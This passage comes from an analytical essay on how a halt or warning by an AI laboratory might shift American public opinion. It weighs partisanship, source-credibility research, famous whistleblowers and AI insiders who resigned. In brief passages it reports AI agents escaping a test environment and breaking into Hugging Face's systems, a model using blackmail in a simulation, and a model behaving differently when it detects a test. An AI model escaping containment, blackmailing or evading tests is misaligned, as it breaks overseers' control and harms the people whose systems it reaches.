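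(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

and the second with probability

(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17

They now disagree strongly about the scientist, as Kahan's participants did in 2011, although neither has any loyalty to protect.

The HPV experiment is harder to explain away because it randomly assigned arguments to advocates, so only something about the advocates can explain the shift. But participants may have honestly thought that an academic who shared their values was more likely to be right. The experiment shows that shared values affect persuasion, but not whether people were protecting their standing.

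Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting how Republicans will react to a halt next month, since under either one they would discount a laboratory they consider partisan. It matters more for changing their reaction. People who doubt the laboratory's reliability should respond to better evidence of it, such as tests that outsiders can repeat or an inspector they already trust, but those who are protecting their standing in their group might ignore that evidence until another member says it is acceptable to agree.

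Researchers can try to separate party loyalty from beliefs about the source's reliability. They can first ask participants how reliable they think a laboratory is, then compare Democrats and Republicans who gave the same answer. They can also pay participants for accurate answers. If payment narrows the gap between the parties, beliefs about the source can't fully explain that gap, because the money gives people no new information about the source.

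### How partisan AI had become by autumn 2026

The parties had not yet taken opposite sides on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The 22-point gap is much too large to be due to chance, but Republicans who held this view were still in the majority in their own party, so they had little reason to fear losing friends by saying so.

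Similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. How a laboratory frames its warning could therefore affect who listens. A warning about losing control of AI starts with support from both parties, while one about data centres' electricity use might sound like a Democratic cause.

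Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Voters who don't much trust their own party on a subject should be less inclined to believe it over a laboratory.

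That could change quickly if party leaders took clear positions. President Trump had already opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If he also called a laboratory's warning a hoax, a Republican who believed the warning would have to disagree with his party's leader and some of his friends.

A chatbot experiment gives some idea of how much a party label can reduce a source's persuasiveness. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of such a belief in three rounds of conversation.

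Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised the Democratic Party. A photograph showed him with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

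| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger message plausibly reduced ChatGPT's influence by between 16% and 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. But ChatGPT kept most of its influence even when people had just read that it favoured their opponents.

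Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of the direction, and this had no detectable effect. People seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was biased against their side rather than to the possibility of bias in general.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also read the conversations for signs of why the warnings worked. People who had seen the stronger message wrote more and argued more. The researchers think this fits a wish to defend one's party, but someone who suspected that ChatGPT was slanted would also have argued with it. The effect was not significantly larger among strong partisans or among people who most disliked the other party, although one might expect it to be if loyalty were the cause. A difference in beliefs about the source explains these results at least as well as loyalty does.

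Subtracting 28% from the expected effect of a halt would be a mistake. The participants were discussing economics with a chatbot rather than reading about a company's decision, and researchers applied the label, rather than a politician the participants admired. ChatGPT also had three chances to answer their objections, while a laboratory that most people know only from a headline has none, so a party label might do it more damage.

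Everything participants read about Altman was true, and it was enough to make him look like an ally of either party. A critic who wants to discredit OpenAI with Republicans or Democrats could easily label him the same way.

### How to tell whether people have assigned a laboratory to a party

Kahan points out in a paper on the Zika virus that people divide along cultural lines over only a very small number of dangers. The HPV vaccine became a partisan issue partly because of Merck's commercial decisions. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, Merck sought a fast review to establish itself before a competitor's vaccine won approval, and this meant that the first approval covered only girls. Many parents then first heard of the vaccine through a political fight over making it compulsory for 12-year-old girls.

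A laboratory could make a similar mistake by announcing a halt together with a demand for a law that only one party supports. People who dislike the law would then have a reason to reject the news about the danger.

A forecaster can look for early signs by asking people to rate each laboratory's political bias on a scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did for ChatGPT. If most people answer "neutral" or "don't know", they haven't yet assigned the laboratory to a party. If they give firm answers, and the laboratory's trust ratings among Democrats and Republicans are moving apart, they probably have.

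A gap between the parties' views of AI does not by itself show that party loyalty is overriding the source. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support compulsory safety tests after a laboratory warns about AI but carries on. If support is 66% and 51% after the laboratory warns and halts, the halt has raised support equally in both parties, although the gap between them is still 15 points. If support is 70% and 42%, Republicans are reacting against the laboratory. With equal numbers from each party, a poll that reported only the total would show a rise of 3.5 points and hide the fall among Republicans.

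A researcher could test whether Republicans object to the laboratory or to halts by describing the same halt to two groups of Republicans, attributing it to this laboratory for one group and to a laboratory they associate with their own party for the other. If Republicans accept the halt only from the second laboratory, the likely reason is party loyalty or distrust of the first. If they reject it from both, they more likely object to the halt itself, and having a Republican announce it would probably not help much.

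## Compare insiders who speak out with organisations that act

People who distrust an AI laboratory may still listen to someone who has just resigned from it. In 2026 the public heard warnings both from researchers who quit and from companies that stopped work. Evidence about one kind of speaker may not apply to the other.

### How a resignation differs from a halt

A laboratory that halts its work can lose far more money than an employee who resigns, but it may recover much of that money if its customers wait. An employee who publicly accuses an employer may never work in the industry again.

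People also suspect the two of different biases. A company speaks through a press office, so people expect it to leave out anything embarrassing (a reporting bias). Someone who has resigned has less reason to hold back, but people may suspect a knowledge bias, because the employees who quit in alarm were probably the most alarmed to begin with.

Competitors can also dismiss a company's sacrifice as advertising. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that when Anthropic limited access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because it was too powerful for wider release, Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own. A former employee is harder to accuse of marketing, though critics can still say he wants attention or revenge.

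A halt has an advantage as evidence that is easy to overlook. A laboratory makes one decision, presumably after senior people have seen the test results, whereas any one of thousands of employees might resign. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 staff, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of quitting in public alarm this year if there is no danger, and a 3 in 3,000 chance if there is. The chance that at least one of them quits is then about 0.63 without danger and 0.95 with it. A listener who starts with a 0.30 belief in the danger and hears of a resignation should move only to

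(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.63) ≈ 0.39

If she hears that at least five people have quit, she should move to about 0.96. But that assumes the five decided independently, and colleagues who talk to each other every day probably didn't.

### Three famous whistleblowers and their documents

The best-known whistleblowers brought documents or spoke when documents were already public, so people can easily credit the whistleblower with influence that came from the documents.

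**Jeffrey Wigand** was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which fired him in 1993. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company knew nicotine was addictive and manipulated its effects. CBS delayed the interview because it feared a lawsuit, then broadcast it in February 1996.

By then, the company's papers had been public for well over a year. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages. They reached Congress and the press in 1994, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a set of articles about them in July 1995. In a 1963 company document, the company's chief lawyer described nicotine as an addictive drug.

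Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit against the tobacco industry in May 1994. Wigand gave evidence in that case but didn't start the litigation. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Wigand probably helped by explaining the documents under oath, but by the end the states' lawyers had millions of other internal pages. Nobody can say how much smaller the settlement would have been without him.

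His effect on smokers is also hard to find. In American government surveys, about 25% of adults smoked in 1993, 1995 and 1997. Most Americans had believed for years that smoking caused lung cancer, so the main thing he could add was that the companies had known too.

**Edward Snowden**, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance in 2013. The polling evidence is better for this case. In October 2010, the Pew Research Center found that 32% of Americans were more worried that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties, while 47% were more worried that they didn't go far enough to protect the country. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first story, 47% were more worried about civil liberties and 35% about protection. Approval of the government's collection of telephone and internet data fell from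 50% that July to 40% in January 2014.

Other events could have shifted opinion between 2010 and 2013, but the later ten-point fall took only six months, and the leaks dominated discussion of the subject throughout that time. In September 2014, as the Islamic State group advanced in Iraq and Syria, half of Americans again said that the policies didn't go far enough.

In January 2014, Pew also found that 56% of Americans wanted the government to prosecute Snowden and 53% disapproved of the data collection. At least 9% must therefore have accepted his information and disapproved of the programme, but still wanted him prosecuted.

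The documents also made it possible to challenge the surveillance in court, which Snowden's word alone could not have done. Earlier in 2013, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was watching them. The first document Snowden leaked was a secret order to a branch of the telephone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful, and Congress ended it the next month.

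William Binney, a senior NSA official, resigned in 2001 and later said publicly that the agency was collecting Americans' communications on a vast scale. He was more senior than Snowden and made a similar accusation before him, but he had no comparable set of documents to publish, and far fewer people have heard of him.

**Frances Haugen** copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook in 2021. On 13 September, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them, without naming her. Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children on 27 September, and Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October. Facebook was therefore responding to the documents and the reporting, before the public knew who she was.

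Facebook's shares fell by 4.9% on the day after Haugen's interview. But the company's services also went down for about six hours that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about 2%. The shares rose the next day, when she testified to the Senate. In November, 76% of Americans polled by CNN said Facebook was making society worse, but a single poll taken afterwards can't show that she changed anyone's mind.

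Her influence on legislation is also hard to separate from efforts already under way. The European Union had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020. In the United States, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a few months after her testimony. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on that bill.

In all three cases, the documents could have persuaded people who knew little about the insider. Internal papers are a kind of reluctant testimony, because the staff who wrote them didn't expect the public to read them. The insiders also mattered, because they decided what to take and gave broadcasters and senators someone to question. Unlike a whistleblower, a laboratory that halts can lawfully publish its own records. But readers may wonder whether it kept some back, a suspicion that a large leak avoids.

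### What happens to ordinary whistleblowers

Famous whistleblowers are a misleading sample because people remember those who succeeded. Studies of corporate fraud include many who never became famous, but these studies have their own selection problem.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases that did not come out through the company's own management, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, exposed 7%.

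The person the media called the whistleblower was sometimes not the one who brought the scandal to light. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, though most people would name Sherron Watkins, an employee.

Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many others hid their identity (the paper gives the share as 45% in one place and 37% in another). Dyck and colleagues point out that these figures probably understate the usual harm from speaking out, because employees who expected the worst treatment would have kept quiet.

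Not all of these whistleblowers were speaking against their own interest. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, and 14% in other industries. A wish to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part in 35% of the cases with a named employee, and 29% of those cases involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal.

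The rewards don't seem to have encouraged false accusations, since weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. In the experiments, by contrast, rewards led people to report false confessions. One likely reason for the difference is that the law rewards insiders only when the government recovers money, so they get nothing for an accusation that fails.

Dyck and colleagues found something similar to Napolitano's problem among financial analysts. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud were already on a leading industry ranking, compared with 9.8% of other analysts who covered the same companies. They suggest that people may believe a whistleblower only if he already has a reputation. Successful analysts may also speak up more because they have less to fear from the company.

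Share prices give a rough measure of whether investors believed the accusations. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure, whoever exposed the fraud. In *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) studied only allegations by employees. They found that prices fell by an average of 2.8% over five days, after allowing for market movements, and by 7.3% when an employee accused the company of manipulating its earnings.

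Much of the gap between 20% and 2.8% probably comes from how the studies chose their cases. Dyck and colleagues kept only serious ones, mostly those that ended in a settlement of at least $3 million, while Bowen and colleagues included allegations that led to much less. The smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of a new warning, because a forecaster doesn't yet know how serious the case will turn out to be. Investors still had reason to take some notice, because the accused companies were more likely than similar ones to correct their published accounts later.

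Fraud is a favourable subject for whistleblowers because it has already happened and can be checked. If an employee says that last year's revenue was false, an auditor can check the claim. Most warnings from AI researchers are harder to check because they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

### The employees' letter and a resignation from Anthropic

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, describes the letter as a request to make slowing down possible later, not a call to slow down at once.

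Most of these people risked very little by signing. Amodei and two of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with his employer. The letter is therefore better evidence of how widespread the concern was than of how strongly anyone felt it. Even as a measure of how many people were concerned, the 1,134 signatures are weaker evidence than 1,134 independent judgements would be, because employees could see that their own bosses supported the letter.

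Jacob Coxon took a greater risk. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In early September, he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, which suggests he expected critics to call it one.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon had given up his Anthropic equity. He had worked there for four months, and employees received no shares until they had stayed for six. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier researchers who left over safety, typically after years in the job and with their shares already secure.

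But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At a later event at Stanford University, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether this undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed it was "blood money" and said that he liked money. The shares should help his credibility, because they make his warning one against his own interest. He would lose money if people believed him and OpenAI's value fell. But Reich's question shows that an audience can see the shares as profit from something the speaker condemns. The climate researchers with large carbon footprints had the same difficulty.

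Coxon also said that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back. If he did, he would recover part of what he had given up, as a laboratory does when it resumes training.

Coxon's first-hand evidence was that colleagues who sounded calm in public were frightened in private. He published no internal documents, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what competition would make companies do next.

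Some of those colleagues then confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same reply, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger said that current models posed no such threat. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, recommended Coxon's posts "in a personal capacity", according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026). Their support makes it hard to argue that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears. It doesn't show that the fears are correct, and people who work together may share the same mistakes.

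Coxon's post was viewed more than 125 million times, according to Mint, but the available polling shows little sign of a matching change in opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, The Straits Times reports. The margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is roughly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed. Any real rise could also have come from Amodei's call for a slowdown, which appeared days after the resignation, or from news about what AI systems had done.

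### Warnings compared with a real incident

Focus groups held that summer suggest that such news may persuade people who are unmoved by a speaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious ran the sessions but does not say who commissioned them or how many people took part.

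The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

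This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because Engagious gives no figures for it. Other changes to the script between the rounds could also have helped. For example, an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction was added, and the claim that AI makes people dumber was replaced with the claim that it is dehumanising. The executives in the first script had not resigned or halted anything, so their failure to persuade conservatives is little evidence of how conservatives would respond to a speaker who had.

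Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies, such as compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those policies may not need to work out who gives the most persuasive warning. The focus groups and the Snowden and Haugen cases both suggest that, to convince people of the danger itself, a laboratory that halts after an incident should probably put the incident first in its announcement and its own sacrifice second.

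## Estimate the size of the effect

After working out how an audience will see a warning, a forecaster still has to estimate how many minds it will change. The closest pooled evidence comes from meta-analyses of source credibility in general, which average the results of many experiments. Most of those experiments compared a trusted source with a different, distrusted one, but a laboratory that halts is still the same source giving the same warning. The averages are therefore more like an upper limit than a forecast of a halt's effect.

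### From effect sizes to percentage points

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. If opinions follow a bell curve, 55% of people lie below a point 0.126 standard deviations above the average. An effect of d = 0.20 would move that point to 0.326, which 63% of people lie below, so support would rise by about 8 percentage points. An effect of d = 0.05 would raise it by about 2.

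For small effects on an opinion that about half of people hold, multiplying d by 40 gives nearly the same answer. The rule overstates the change when support is very low or very high, because fewer people are then close to changing sides.

### What experiments on credible sources find

*Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) found that differences between sources explained an average of 9% of the variation in persuasion, rising to 16% when the sources differed in expertise.

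Nine per cent sounds small, but it isn't. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation r, which is 0.3 here, and for two groups of equal size

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.63

An effect that large would raise support from 55% to about 77%.

This is too high for a forecast, because Wilson and Sherrell averaged over studies that reported significant findings. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and many researchers each test it with 50 people per group. Their results will vary widely by chance, and only those above about 0.40 will be significant. The significant results will average about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. The 16% is also the wrong figure for a halt, because it is for expertise and a halt bears mainly on trustworthiness.

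Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, did not require a significant result. They combined 53 sets of data, from 4,502 people, in which researchers had measured attitudes at least twice after the message. On the first measurement, credible sources beat less credible ones by d = 0.35 on a method that gives large studies most of the weight, and by 0.42 on one that lets small studies count for more. (The advantage had shrunk by the second measurement.)

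They left out experiments in which participants hadn't noticed that one source was less credible than the other. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means 0.35 is the effect of a difference in credibility that people noticed, and a halt may not produce a difference that people notice.

### Why credibility matters less to people with an opinion

Kumkale and colleagues argue that people judge by whatever seems most relevant, and that their own opinions, their knowledge and the arguments in the message usually seem more relevant than who is speaking. Someone who hears a speech about gun control, for example, already has an opinion, and she probably trusts it more than she trusts a stranger. But if the speech is about peace talks between two countries she knows nothing about, she has little to go on except the speaker.

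Their results fit this. The last column applies each effect to an audience in which 55% would agree with the less credible source.

| What people brought to the message | d just after it | Plausible range | Agreement with the credible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.91 | 81% |
| No opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 72% |
| An opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 | 68% |
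| An opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 | 64% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Among people with opinions, it also made almost no difference whether the issue affected them personally (0.33 if it did and 0.31 if it didn't).

Kumkale and colleagues inferred from the topic whether participants had an opinion, so they counted experiments on abortion as involving an opinion and experiments on a made-up product as not involving one. Participants were not randomly assigned to have an opinion, so other differences between the topics could explain part of the gap.

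Most people now have some opinion on whether AI development should slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 68% called slowing it either good or bad, so the lower two rows are the better guide on that question. But a laboratory may also make a narrow claim that few people have considered, such as that its new model behaves differently when it detects a test. Credibility should matter more for a claim like this, and a halt could persuade many people of it while barely changing their views on policy.

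The laboratory might also have more influence on people who have an opinion but little confidence in it. Kumkale and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### How much other choices about a message matter

Research on persuasive messages provides a benchmark. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of making a case, such as with or without a story, or with or without humour. The typical average difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of 0.10, or d = 0.20.

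That figure describes the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message, so it could be very small even if both versions persuaded many people.

The results also varied widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated *prediction intervals*, the ranges in which the next study's result should fall 95% of the time. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range included results in both directions. On average, it ran from a correlation of −0.17 to one of 0.37, or from about −0.35 to 0.80 in d. So even if one kind of message is better on average, it could do worse in a particular campaign.

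O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the audience and circumstances, using the conditions that earlier researchers had recorded, did little to narrow such a range. Even when they picked the condition with the largest effect for each choice, the correlation typically rose by only 0.06, for example from 0.11 to 0.17.

This ought to worry anyone who expects a precise forecast from a careful study of expectations, motives and party loyalty. O'Keefe and Hoeken did not cover differences between sources, and they point out that most of the recorded conditions were easy to code. An audience's suspicions about a speaker may matter more than whether a message appeared in print. Still, a forecaster should give a wide range and expect some results outside it.

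### When a speaker seems more honest but no more persuasive

A *two-sided message* includes arguments against its own position, so it is a small-scale case of speaking against one's interest. Researchers can use such messages to test whether an audience that finds a speaker more honest also agrees with the speaker more.

O'Keefe had reviewed these messages in 1999. According to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, he combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The article's title holds only under certain conditions, because the result depended on whether the speaker answered the opposing arguments and whether the message was an advertisement:

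| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Not an advertisement, objections answered | Higher | Higher |
| Not an advertisement, objections left unanswered | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Advertisement, objections answered (few studies) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Advertisement, objections left unanswered | Higher | No reliable difference |

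The last row matters most for a company. A carmaker that admits its car is slow and says nothing more seems more honest but doesn't persuade more buyers.

One explanation is that credibility has little influence on what people buy. Another is that the admission makes buyers trust the carmaker more but also tells them that the car is slow, and the two effects cancel out. A halt has no such offsetting effect, because stopping work gives people no reason to think the danger is smaller. The extra trust might therefore produce more agreement than it does in advertising.

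Martin Eisend pooled the experiments on two-sided advertising again in 2006, but O'Keefe and Hoeken left his review out of theirs because it included several results from the same participants or the same pair of messages.

### How far to trust the averages

The experiments behind these averages were mostly small. Kumkale and colleagues had about 85 people per data set, and the three largest effects they kept, between 1.38 and 1.62, each came from fewer than 50 people. The average effect in the 12 data sets with at least 150 people was only about 0.22.

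This pattern would appear if small studies were published mainly when their results were striking. But all 12 of the larger sets concerned topics on which people already had opinions, so their effects should have been smaller anyway. The two explanations are hard to separate because every experiment on an unfamiliar topic had fewer than 100 people. The figure of 0.75 for people with no opinion and little knowledge is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. Kumkale and colleagues did search for unpublished work and reanalysed old theses, which should have reduced any publication bias.

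Many experiments also used a single topic, and results can differ by topic. James McCroskey's 1966 experiments, which Kumkale and colleagues included, used two topics. When the message contained evidence, his credible source was more persuasive than the less credible one on capital punishment (d = 0.30) but slightly less persuasive on federal control of education (d = −0.18). In his second experiment, the effect for education was d = 0.31. A researcher who had run only the first experiment, and only on education, might have concluded that credibility makes a message less persuasive.

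Greater credibility may sometimes backfire. Ruby Dholakia and Brian Sternthal asked in the title of a 1977 paper whether highly credible sources were "persuasive facilitators or persuasive liabilities". The following year, Sternthal, Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found that a highly credible source was more persuasive with people who opposed its position, but a moderately credible one was more persuasive with people who already agreed. They suggested that supporters think up their own arguments to help a weak advocate, but feel no need to help a strong one.

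If that holds for AI, a halt will mostly affect people who don't yet want a slowdown. Those who already do may welcome it without becoming more committed.

The evidence on speakers who go against their own interest is thinner than the evidence on credibility. The main experiments appeared between 1966 and 2001, before psychologists commonly *preregistered* their studies (published the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data). Without a preregistered plan, readers can't tell how many other analyses the researchers tried first. Several of these experiments also used only students. A large preregistered replication of the comparison between reluctant, biased and neutral speakers would deserve more weight than the original studies, and a forecaster should look for one before relying on them.

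Recent experiments on political persuasion are much larger. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They used one testing company's complete archive, so selective publication could not distort the results. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasive advertising were of limited use in predicting which ones would work. The theory that people reward a speaker's sacrifice may be no better at predicting whether a particular warning will persuade.

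The source may also matter much less than the message. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, damaging facts about ChatGPT's maker reduced the chatbot's influence by only a little more than a quarter.

### How far messages have moved beliefs about AI risk

Few studies have measured how a warning about AI affects people's beliefs, and none of them varied the speaker. They can still show how much those beliefs could change.

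Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages on it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). Most participants read neutral explanations, which described AI systems either as if they were people or as tools. The wording made little or no difference to their views, much as one would expect from O'Keefe and Hoeken's results.

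Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers, and a report by Anthropic in which its own model used blackmail in a simulation. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

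Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures leave little doubt that answers changed, but they don't measure the size of the change.

The results on whether participants became more worried about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had read. This may be partly because the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. If fewer people would accept the stronger statements regardless of what they had read, the change could have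 hidden a real increase in worry. The wording of the questions on safety testing also changed, which may partly explain the drop in confidence.

Two of the three readings involved relevant speakers: a prominent insider who had left his job and a company that reported bad news about its own product. But everyone in the group read all three, so the experiment can't show whether the speakers made the facts more persuasive.

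*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 20-point rise in the median estimate at the Harvard event, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven broad bands, so a few answers could move the median from one band to the next. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% stayed in the same band.

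People who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kumkale and colleagues also found that the least informed people changed their views most, although the change here came from the whole message, not just its source.

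Even 6 points is probably larger than the effect of a headline. The audience spent an hour on the subject. The speaker, Nate Soares, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the survey's two authors, so some people may have raised their answers because they knew what he hoped to hear. Asking the same people before and after a message can also make its effect look larger.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at the public as a whole and were much less encouraged. They note that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls despite three years of prominent warnings, and that very few people searched online for "AI extinction". When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk had the least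 in every demographic group.

They suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and were arguing for a change of strategy. They also wanted to know what would make people act, which is a harder test than whether people believe a warning. Steady polls don't rule out an effect, since concern might have fallen without the warnings. The paper also dates from November 2025, before the incidents and halts of 2026. It is still a good reason to doubt that one more warning about catastrophe will change public opinion much, even if the speaker has lost something by giving it.

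### A starting estimate for a warning against interest

No single study measures the effect a forecaster needs, but she can estimate it from two numbers. The first is the effect of a large difference in credibility on people who already have an opinion, which is about 0.3 at most. The second is the share of that difference that the speaker's sacrifice produces.

Suppose people rate untrustworthy sources 2 out of 7 for trust and trustworthy ones 5, and a halt raises a laboratory's rating from 3.5 to 4.1. That 0.6-point rise is a fifth of the 3-point gap between untrustworthy and trustworthy sources. If persuasion rises in proportion to trust, the effect is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which would raise support for a slowdown from 55% to a little over 57%. These ratings are invented, but a pilot survey could supply real ones.

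Before any such survey, a reasonable estimate is that a laboratory's warning would shift opinion by a d of 0.05 to 0.10 more if the laboratory halted its work than if it carried on. That is 2 to 4 percentage points on a familiar policy question, measured just after people learn of the halt. No effect is quite possible, and so is a small negative one among people who suspect the laboratory's motives. An effect above 0.30 would be surprising, because it would mean that one decision by a laboratory had shifted opinion as much as replacing a distrusted source with a trusted one.

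The estimate should be higher for a narrow technical claim on which people have no opinion, and for a laboratory that starts with little credibility but isn't widely suspected of seeking publicity. It should be lower for a poll of the whole public than for an experiment in which everyone reads about the halt. If only half the public hears about the halt, a 3-point effect among them becomes 1.5 points in the poll, and an ordinary survey of 1,000 or 2,000 people probably wouldn't detect it.

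## Allow for fading over time

A halt that adds 2 to 4 points to support for a slowdown when people first hear of it may add almost nothing a month later. People remember some of what they read, but they soon stop connecting it with whoever said it. A trusted speaker's advantage therefore tends to fade faster than the message's overall effect.

### Trusted and distrusted sources after four weeks

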